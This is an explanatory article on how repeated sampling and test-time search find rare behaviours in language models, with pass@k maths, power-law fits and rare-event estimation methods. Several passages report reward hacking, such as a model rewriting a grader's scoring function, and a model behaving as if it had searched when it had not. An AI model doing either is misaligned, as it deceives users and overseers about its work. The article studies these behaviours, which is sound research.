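# How far repeated self-refinement and test-time search surface rare high-reward behaviours in language models

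## What it means for a behaviour to be rare, and the two steps of finding it

Test-time search methods get better answers from a language model after its training has ended. A language model is a program that continues text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The simplest method puts the same question to the model many times and keeps the best answer. Other methods have the model criticise and rewrite its answer, or build an answer piece by piece and drop weak pieces along the way. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "inference refinement" for search, feedback and self-correction that leave the parameters unchanged, and treats training as a separate stage.

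Search helps most when a model can do something but rarely does it. For example, a model might write a correct proof of a certain theorem only once in 10,000 tries. Once in 10,000 tries, another model, whose programs are scored by an automatic grader, might leave the problem unsolved and rewrite the scoring function to get 100%. Only the proof is desirable, but both behaviours are equally rare.

### The probability of a whole answer

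Language models work in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, which *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) writes out by the chain rule of probability. For a prompt z and an answer made of tokens x₁ to x_T:

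P(answer | z) = P(x₁ | z) × P(x₂ | z, x₁) × … × P(x_T | z, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A model that predicts one token at a time defines a probability distribution over all complete answers. That distribution, before any search, is the model's *prior*, which theory papers often call the "base policy". It depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex with nucleus sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The model then can't produce any answer that needs a token outside that set.

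A *rare behaviour* is an answer or course of action that a model has a low probability, p, of producing in one sampled output for a given query. There is no agreed cut-off for how low p must be. It is the total probability of all the texts that amount to the same behaviour, such as every correct proof of a theorem, however the model words it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The probability of one exact wording says little about rarity because nearly every particular long text is improbable. Even if every token in a 1,000-token answer had a probability of 99%, the whole answer would have a probability of only about 1 in 23,000.

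Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that show how widely Codex's success rate varies. The probability that a single try produced a working program was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing certain odd numbers, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a string.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate of an unwelcome behaviour called "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or about 1 in 2,800. This is an average over many different conversations, so the behaviour could be common on a few prompts and never happen on a great many others.

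### True reward and the scoring signal

The *true reward* of an answer is how good it is by the standard that matters, whether or not anyone can measure it during the search. The *scoring signal* is whatever the search uses to judge answers. It can come from a proof checker such as Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof, or from a suite of tests that runs a candidate program on sample inputs. Where no such checker exists, developers often train a *reward model*, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe as a function from a question and a candidate answer to a number. Some reward models score the finished answer and others score each step of the reasoning. The signal can also be just a model's rating of its own work.

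A correct proof that Lean accepts earns a high score and a high true reward, while altering the grader earns only the high score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from information surrounding the task, and tampering with the evaluation functions. This behaviour is called specification gaming, and Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found it in every frontier model tested, on coding and other tasks.

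### How many tries it takes

Suppose a model makes k independent tries at one problem. Independent means that each try starts afresh from the same prompt, with no earlier answer in view, so each succeeds with the same probability p. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the proof, with p = 1/10,000, the figures run like this:

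| Independent tries | Chance of at least one correct proof |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

If a behaviour has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing on each try, 10,000 independent tries still have a 37% chance of missing it, which is higher than people tend to expect. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p tries, where p is its probability on each try, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes ten times as many tries.

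Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model which gives every sequence a probability above zero will solve every problem if the number of samples is unlimited. This guarantee is of little practical use unless p, the probability that a single sample succeeds, is large enough to find a solution within a budget that somebody would pay.

Researchers usually report results over a set of problems, and the standard measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems. Chen and colleagues took the measure from Kulal and colleagues and worked out how to estimate it properly. They generate n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction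 is the share of all possible batches of k answers, drawn from those n, that contain no correct answer.

If one of 200 answers is right, half of all batches of 100 drawn from them contain it, so the estimate for k = 100 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 1/200 into the formula for a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 39%. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because the formula's curve flattens as p grows.

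The order of averaging also matters. For the three Codex problems above, 100 tries make success almost certain on two and give about a 39% chance on the hardest, so pass@100 is about 80%. Averaging the three single-try success rates first and then applying the formula would give almost 100%, which would hide the hard problem. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can also follow a smooth power law overall even though no single problem in it does.

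Some researchers, including Brown and colleagues, call pass@k "coverage". Theorists use that word for a different quantity, which compares two distributions, so readers may need to check which meaning a paper uses.

### Generating and recognising

The table gives the chance that the model's outputs include a correct proof, but it doesn't show whether anyone can find that proof. Every search method has to *generate* the behaviour and then *recognise* it among the model's other outputs.

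Chen and colleagues' results separate the two steps because they compared ways of choosing from the same number of samples. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of their problems on a single try. In 100 tries, it wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems, and running the tests was enough to pick it out. When they instead chose the program to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%, which left most of the gain from extra sampling unused.

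*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this loss the generation-verification gap and defines it as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. The gap can't be negative, because selection can't return a correct answer that the model never wrote, and it reaches zero only if the selector picks a correct answer whenever the model has written one.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can grow as sampling continues. On competition mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 100 to 10,000 per problem, and pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried choosing one final answer by majority vote and with a reward model, but the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting returns the most common answer, so it won't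 choose a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 samples, however many samples are drawn. A reward model isn't limited in this way. On a separate set of grade-school word problems, where the same selection methods also levelled off, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the small model's correct solutions by hand. Over 90% had sound reasoning, even on problems where correct answers were infrequent, so at least on this set, a better selection method would have had sound reasoning to detect.

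Rarity also makes recognition harder. If only one proof in 10,000 is correct, a checker that wrongly passes one flawed proof in a thousand would approve about ten flawed proofs for each correct one. A signal that scores the intended solution and the shortcut equally doesn't help in choosing between them. If a single task allowed both, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a search that stopped at the first answer with full marks would end on the shortcut half the time. A better scoring signal would change those odds, but more draws would not.

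### What a method can change

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides test-time methods by whether they change the "proposal distribution" from which answers are drawn or how a verifier works on those answers. Counting the number of draws separately helps, because the buyer pays for each one. On this division, a method can draw more answers, choose better among them, or draw from a different distribution.

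Drawing more answers increases k, the number of answers, but doesn't change p, the chance that any one answer shows the behaviour. Choosing better among the answers changes neither, and it can't succeed more often than pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k answers shows the behaviour. *Best-of-n* combines the two steps by drawing n independent answers and returning the one with the highest score. Most papers use it as the baseline for other methods.

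Changing the distribution is the only way to change p itself. If p rises from 1/10,000 to 1/1,000, the number of tries needed for 95% confidence of seeing the behaviour at least once falls from 30,000 to 3,000. The crudest way to change the distribution is to adjust the temperature, a sampling setting that evens out the token probabilities as it rises. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred, because a large batch benefits from variety.

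In *self-refinement*, earlier attempts and criticisms of them are added to the prompt, and the model samples its next answer given all that text. The new p is not guaranteed to be higher, because a misleading first attempt could make the right answer less likely.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and search over partial answers takes advantage of this. Suppose a proof needs four steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, given that the earlier steps are right. Whole proofs then succeed once in 10,000 tries. If the search has a reliable way to check each step as soon as it appears, it can keep a correct step and continue from there, which takes an average of ten tries per step and forty in all. The saving depends entirely on that check. For most problems nobody has a reliable one for unfinished work, so researchers train reward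 models to score single steps.

Training, like self-critique, changes the distribution, so Snell and colleagues put the two in the same category. The change from training is permanent, and training is not strictly a form of test-time search.

### Why the rare cases matter

The simplest reason to look for rare answers is that some are very valuable. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Lean proofs for open mathematical problems. Their best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős at a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent that only alternated between writing and checking resolved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. Lean recognised the correct proofs, so almost all the money went on generating candidates.

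Prices like these also limit how rare a behaviour can be and still be found in practice. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems one attempt each at 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the others none. Further attempts with bigger budgets and varied set-ups brought Astra's total to five, but two of the three additional problems were solved in only one attempt out of three. A one-in-three success rate is not rare by the standard of the running examples, and three attempts with varying set-ups give only a very rough estimate of p. At $300 an attempt, 10,000 attempts at one problem would cost $3 million, whereas a small model that writes a short program in seconds could make that many attempts in an afternoon.

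A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it, and a single announced success is weak evidence that it can do so reliably. Adamczewski and Bloom, partly following a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, complain that announced AI proofs are "a numerator without a denominator" because the public hears about the successes but seldom learns how many attempts were made. We can't estimate p without that number.

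Developers have the same problem with behaviour they don't want. Williams and colleagues tested models before release by having them answer real past conversations, and they concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula, the chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5%. Test sets are usually far smaller. Jones and colleagues put them at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. If the grader-altering shortcut had a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every query, a test of 1,000 queries would miss it nine times out of ten. A service that handled a billion queries a day would produce it about 100,000 times in that day.

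Search gives a single user the same exposure. If a system draws 30,000 answers to one coding task and returns the highest-scoring one, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the answers uses the shortcut and gets full marks. Selecting hard on a flawed score can therefore lower the true reward, an effect known as over-optimisation. A developer who has looked at a few hundred ordinary answers from the same model will most likely never have seen the behaviour that the system then returns to its user.

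## Independent sampling and the cost of rare successes

If the scoring signal accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, finding a rare success requires only generating enough answers to include one. Lean's proof checker comes close to this ideal. Test suites are further from it because some pass faulty programs.

### Large Language Monkeys

Much of what researchers know about repeated sampling comes from data that Brown and colleagues released with *Large Language Monkeys* in 2024. They used five sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, MATH contains harder math problems, MiniF2F-MATH asks for proofs in Lean, and CodeContests asks for programs that solve contest puzzles. SWE-bench Lite contains real GitHub issues, which a model must fix by editing the project's code so that its tests pass. For the first four sets, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers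 per problem from two Llama 3 models. Each attempt at a SWE-bench issue takes a whole session of reading and editing files, so they limited those to 250 per issue and used a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

Pass@k kept rising on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best system solved 43% in a single attempt. Some of the smallest models gained most in relative terms. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, though that figure probably overstates its ability. An attempt at a MATH problem counts as a success if the final answer is right, and many of the answers are short numbers, so a model with 10,000 guesses will get some right by luck. On CodeContests, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.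 Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models' training data contained too little code.

Sampling a cheap model several times could also cost less than sampling a better one once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. The better model size depended on the task. For a fixed amount of computation, the smaller Llama model solved more of the MATH, GSM8K and Lean problems than the larger one, but the larger one almost always solved more of the CodeContests problems.

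The rise to 56% is large, but if the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each issue on every attempt, it would have fixed over 99% of them within 30 attempts. As with the three Codex problems, the average doesn't show the hard cases, which here are the issues the model almost never fixes.

### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that the curve log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^b, with a and b fitted to the data, described most of their results well, but not those on the Lean problems. Once pass@k is high, this curve amounts to a power law for the failures, so each tenfold increase in tries cuts the share of unsolved problems by the same factor.

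For a single problem, the failure rate after k independent attempts is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so it shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models. The failure rate fell exponentially on each of 128 MATH problems, but the average over the same problems followed a power law because of how p varies from problem to problem.

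In an invented benchmark of 800 problems, p is about 1/10 for 400 problems, 1/100 for 200, 1/1,000 for 100, and so on, with each group half the size of the one before. Thirty tries per problem solve nearly all of the first group and leave about 400 problems unsolved. Three hundred tries leave about 200, and 3,000 leave about 100. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more tries, but each tenfold increase in sampling only halves the number of unsolved problems.

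Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give the general form. Let P(p) be the density of success probabilities across the problems, and suppose that near zero it looks like c·p^(α−1), where c and α are positive constants. The average failure rate is

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k P(p) dp

For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so only problems with p around 1/k or lower contribute much. Putting in the form of P near zero and substituting z = kp turns the right-hand side into c·k^(−α) times ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz. That last integral doesn't depend on k. It is the Gamma function Γ(α), a fixed number for any given α, which leaves

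1 − pass@k ≈ c Γ(α) k^(−α)

The exponent α describes how concentrated the benchmark's problems are near p = 0. When α is low, many problems are nearly impossible and progress is slow. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many tries, which is twice as many if α is 1 and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1.

Meir and colleagues measured an α of 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. If the density is 0.34·p^(−0.66) for all p from 0 to 1, then c is 0.34. Since Γ(0.34) is about 2.62, the formula becomes 0.89·k^(−0.34).

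| Tries per problem | Share of problems unsolved (α = 0.34) | Chance of failure on one problem with p = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 8.5% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | practically zero |

The average p in this example is about 25%, but 4.4% of the problems have a p below 1/10,000, and these make up most of the problems still unsolved after 10,000 tries. Each halving of the unsolved share takes 7.7 times as many tries as the one before.

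Schaeffer and colleagues proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the density of p has this kind of tail near zero. Without the tail, there should be no power law, and they found such a case in data on jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps trying to make a model comply with a harmful request. For most of the models, failed attacks followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B they fell faster than a power law, because the attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts. A developer would welcome a heavy tail here, since it consists of requests that the model almost never obeys.

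### Sampling curves for newer models

Theorem provers are still sampled many times per problem because Lean checks every attempt automatically. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition. The model started every proof from scratch. It solved 48 problems with 32 tries each, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. Even if the extra tries in the last doubling went only to the 584 problems still unsolved, they would amount to about 600,000 proof attempts for five more solutions. At the reported average of 18,700 tokens per attempt, that is more than 2 billion tokens for each additional problem solved.

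A better prior can help more than many extra samples. On MiniF2F, an easier set of competition problems, the same model solved 89.8% within 32 tries, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about twenty times larger, solved 88.9% within 8,192 tries.

For general-purpose models, the published curves tend to cover far fewer samples. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the FrontierMath test 32 times. Its 290 problems are very hard, and their answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses hardly matter. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with one run and 46% with 32. Going from one run to two added 16 solved problems, while going from 16 to 32 added four. Under a pure power law, every doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, but here the fraction fell from 8% to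 2.5%. This looks more like a curve approaching a ceiling, with a large group of problems for which p, the chance of success in a single run, is zero or extremely small.

Epoch AI guessed that the ceiling for GPT-5 was below 50%. To check this, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and none of the runs succeeded. That result would be almost impossible if each problem had a 1/100 chance of success per try, but it would still happen 37% of the time if the chance were 1/1,000. Epoch AI concedes that its check could miss such rare successes. It gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of solving it is 1/1,024 per try, so the model needs about 709 tries for an even chance of success.

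Newer models solved problems that no earlier run had solved. On Tier 4, a separate set of 48 FrontierMath problems, all earlier runs of all models had together solved 13. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that one run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four new ones. Sampling still helped later models, and could also substitute for a stronger version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of Tier 4, the same share as GPT-5.4 Pro.

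An attempt by an AI agent can now run to millions of tokens, which makes large samples impractical. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models five attempts per task under each set of conditions. Their main curves follow attempts as they get longer, with repeated submissions along the way, so they don't show the effect of independent draws. They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones for the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most on questions that the models answered without tools and least on tasks in a persistent environment such as a computer terminal, probably because a shorter attempt at a long task may run out of budget before the work is done, which lowers p. Newer models solved more tasks and usually solved them more reliably, but reductions in token use were less consistent.

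Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the pooled success counts from n tries per problem generally can't determine pass@k for any k above n, nor the exponent α. Adding problems to the benchmark doesn't help, because the counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a problem's success probability per try. Many different distributions of p share those averages. Singh and Singh constructed two that give identical counts for 64 tries, but the failure rate falls as 1/(k + 1) in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

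They then used Brown and colleagues' data to work out what an evaluation with only 16 tries per problem could have established. For the larger Llama model on MATH, the possible failure rates at 1,000 tries differed by a factor of more than 2,600. A forecaster can narrow that range by assuming a shape for the distribution of p, but then the forecast depends on the assumption. The same Llama model never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, and even 10,000 tries per problem are too few to distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in 100,000.

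### The coverage coefficient

Theorists express the cost of independent sampling as a ratio between two distributions. One is the prior, π. The other is a target policy, π*, which is any distribution over answers that does well at the task. In its simplest form, the *coverage coefficient* for a prompt x is the largest factor by which the target makes an answer y more probable than the prior does:

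C = max over y of π*(y | x) / π(y | x)

If the target always gives one particular answer, which the prior gives with probability p, then C is 1/p. If many answers with total probability p count as the same behaviour, the most favourable target is the prior restricted to those answers. This makes each of them 1/p times as probable, so C is again 1/p. For a proof that the model finds once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000.

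*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, the coverage profile Cov_M, which is the probability that an answer drawn from the target distribution is at least M times as likely under the target as under the model. The paper gives upper and lower bounds for best-of-n, assuming that selection uses the true reward.

The first bound gives a sufficient number of samples. If n is at least 2M·log(1/ε) and Cov_M is at most 1/2, the expected reward of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most Cov_M + ε. When M is just above C, Cov_M is zero, so about 2C·log(1/ε) samples reduce the shortfall to ε. For the one-in-10,000 proof and a shortfall of 5%, this is about 60,000 samples. The exact formula for a single problem gives about 30,000, so the general bound is only twice as high as necessary.

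The second bound concerns how many samples are necessary. For any prior, any target and any n of at least 2, there is a pass-or-fail task on which best-of-n falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2n. In this task, the correct answers are exactly those whose ratio is at least 2n. If the target gives a correct answer with probability q, then by the definition of the ratio, the prior gives one with probability at most q/(2n). The chance that n draws include a correct answer is at most n times that, or q/2, so best-of-n succeeds at most half as often as the target.

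In words, best-of-n needs a number of samples proportional to the coverage coefficient. For a single behaviour of probability p, the same argument gives

chance of at least one success in n draws ≤ n·p = n/C

An even chance of success therefore requires at least C/2 draws. Chen, Huang and colleagues state their bound for best-of-n, but the proof doesn't depend on how the final answer is chosen. No selection rule can beat pass@n, so the bound holds for every method restricted to independent draws from the prior. It doesn't cover self-refinement, which changes the distribution from one draw to the next.

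The usual measures of a model's training can be a poor guide to its coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs and tracked the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the data's distribution and the model's. KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Because KL divergence is an average, it can improve while the model loses some of the rare good answers that would have appeared in a large sample. For large n, the coverage profile predicted pass@n better than KL divergence did.

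### Wasting fewer draws

With p fixed, the only way to get more successes from the same number of attempts is to use the attempts better. Meir and colleagues do this by changing the order in which a pool of problems is attempted. Their baseline works on one problem until it succeeds and then moves to the next, so a single nearly impossible problem can use up the whole budget. Their method, Reset-and-Discard, gives every problem one attempt, drops the solved ones and repeats. They prove that no other schedule of independent attempts does better on average when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard.

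When α is below 1, the number of problems the baseline solves grows only as t^α, where t is the total number of attempts. With an unlimited supply of problems, the number Reset-and-Discard solves grows in proportion to t. When Meir and colleagues replayed Brown and colleagues' recorded attempts on SWE-bench Lite, Reset-and-Discard solved as many issues as the baseline with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

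The baseline is weak, though. A tester who allows each problem at most n tries and stops at the first success makes the same number of attempts as n full rounds of Reset-and-Discard and solves the same problems. Reset-and-Discard does better when the budget runs out early, because it has solved the easy problems by then.

Dropping solved problems changes the exponent for the number of problems solved per attempt from α to 1. The exponent for pass@k doesn't change, because the share of problems solved after n rounds is still pass@n. In the worked example with α = 0.34, where each problem gets up to 10,000 attempts, stopping at the first success reduces the average number of attempts per problem from 10,000 to about 590. Measured against total attempts, the unsolved share then falls with an exponent of α/(1 − α), about 0.52, instead of 0.34. But a rare success takes as many attempts as before,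 so a proof with a p of 1/10,000 still needs 10,000 on average. Dropping solved problems also relies on the checker, because a problem with a wrongly accepted answer never gets another attempt.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, economise on calls to the verifier. Independent draws often repeat each other, and checking ten versions of the same wrong answer is a waste. Their method first draws a large pool of answers and then picks a small, varied subset for the verifier to check. To measure variety, it uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Each answer gets a vector h, the average of the final layer's hidden states over all its tokens. The novelty of an answer, given the answers already picked, is

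novelty(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the answers already picked

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Suppose λ is 1 and all vectors have length 1. Every answer starts with a novelty of 1. After one pick, an exact copy of the picked answer has a novelty of 1/2, and after nine picks of that same answer, a copy has a novelty of 1/10. An answer whose vector is perpendicular to all the picked ones stays at 1. The method starts with a random answer and keeps adding the most novel one remaining.

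Tuyls and colleagues counted how many answers the verifier had to check to find a correct one, and compared this with picking from the pool at random. For the mid-sized model Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the count improved by over 50% on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. For Phi-4, it improved threefold on the hardest questions in Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states carry less useful information. The method also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel but are no more likely to be correct.

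These savings are constant factors in the number of checks. The pool still has to contain a correct answer, and because its draws are independent, its size has to grow in proportion to 1/p. Choosing among finished draws can't change α either. Tuyls and colleagues say the method uses no less computation than ordinary sampling, and they recommend it where checking is expensive, such as when experts have to mark the answers.

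Another version adds a novelty bonus to the token scores while the model is writing, which steers each new answer away from the previous ones. The draws are then no longer independent, and p can change. In a test with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the 200 hardest MATH questions that were still solvable, this version tended to solve fewer questions than ordinary sampling at small budgets, and it solved more only after somewhere between 512 and 640 answers per question. It saved no running time compared with drawing more ordinary answers.

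## Estimating the probability of behaviours too rare to observe

A developer who draws 10,000 answers from a model and never sees a certain behaviour has still learned something about its probability, p. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n independent tries would all miss the behaviour only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

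p ≈ 3/n

In 10,000 independent tries, gpt-4o-mini never gamed its specification. The upper bound on its probability of doing so per try is therefore 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300, and the result is compatible with a probability of 1 in 5,000, 1 in a billion or zero.

The bound also assumes that the tester recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. If the detector misses half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. Measuring p takes far more tries than bounding it. The relative standard error of an estimate from n tries is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p tries. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an event with a probability of one in a billion would require about 100 billion outputs.

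### Rare prompts and rare draws

As with the rate of calculator hacking, an average of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has a 1/10,000 chance of producing the behaviour on each draw, or that one prompt in 10,000 produces it every time. Drawing 30,000 answers to a single prompt would probably expose the behaviour in the first case but almost certainly miss it in the second.

Someone searching for a proof of a given theorem has a fixed prompt, so only rarity across repeated draws matters. A chatbot developer also has to consider rarity across prompts, because users keep supplying new ones. The methods for estimating small probabilities mostly deal with one kind of rarity or the other, and an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other.

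### Single tokens over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rarity over prompts in a deliberately simple form, which they call low-probability estimation. A program assembles random prompts according to a fixed distribution D, for example by stringing together hexadecimal characters or common English words, and draws each token independently. The model M then predicts one more token at temperature 0, which means that it always picks the most likely one. The same prompt therefore always gives the same output, and all the randomness comes from the prompts. The task is to estimate the share of prompts x after which the model outputs a chosen target token t:

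Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D

Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight distributions to get reference probabilities, then chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The methods under test could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually have missed the target.

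Two of their methods use *importance sampling*. They draw prompts from an altered distribution Q that makes the target more common, then correct for the alteration. Each prompt x that produces the target counts as D(x)/Q(x), its original probability divided by its altered one. Every other prompt counts as zero, and the estimate is the average over all draws. Suppose the true probability is 1/10,000 and Q makes every successful prompt 1,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 draws will then succeed, each counting as 1/1,000, so the average will be about 1/10,000.

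The difficulty is choosing Q. Wu and Hilton's simpler version adjusts the odds of each token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the model's score for the target. A more elaborate version takes a random walk through whole prompts, swapping one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

Both versions still have to find prompts that produce the target. *Activation extrapolation* avoids this by working with the model's activations, such as its hidden states. Wu and Hilton's main method of this type records the activations just before the final output step for n random prompts. It splits each set of activations into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. This gives n² synthetic activations (over 4 billion in their test), and the estimate is the share that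 would make the model output the target. The method works only if the two parts vary independently.

Both versions of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, which beat a cruder method that fitted a bell curve to the target's score. The simpler version did better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version did better on the larger ones, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

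Wu and Hilton also describe a case in which importance sampling can't work. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. If a model computed the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, nobody could find a prompt that leads to a particular output, but anyone could estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. Any method that needs to find an example of the behaviour will give an estimate of zero in this case.

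This is early work, and the results may not carry over to long answers from large models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried a different method on the same small models and prompts. *Splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Let s be the margin by which the target token's score beats that of its strongest rival, so the model outputs the target when s reaches zero. With rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_m, all below zero,

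Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_m)

If each factor is 1/10, eight factors get down to 1 in 100 million, and a modest sample is enough to measure each one.

The procedure starts with a population of activations. At each threshold, it discards those that fall short, copies the survivors and moves the copies at random without letting them drop below the threshold. The random moves favour activations that are typical under a probability distribution fitted to real prompts. The estimated probability is the product of the survival rates at each threshold.

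Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found a prompt that produced them. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting was the least biased, but its errors varied more from token to token than those of activation extrapolation.

The better method depends on how the tester scores errors. Splitting beat activation extrapolation at all three model sizes when over- and underestimates counted equally on a logarithmic scale. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might well prefer that bias.

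The scoring may also have contributed to importance sampling's success in the original comparison. Wu and Hilton's loss function is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer estimating an unknown p wouldn't have.

Splitting in activation space depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the tail of the real one. Parulekar and Liu used a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution, but it treats the coordinates of the activations as independent. They traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal prompts to a tail mismatch. The procedure can also reach activations that no actual prompt would produce. The reference values are also unreliable for very rare behaviours, since 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

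### Repeated draws on one prompt

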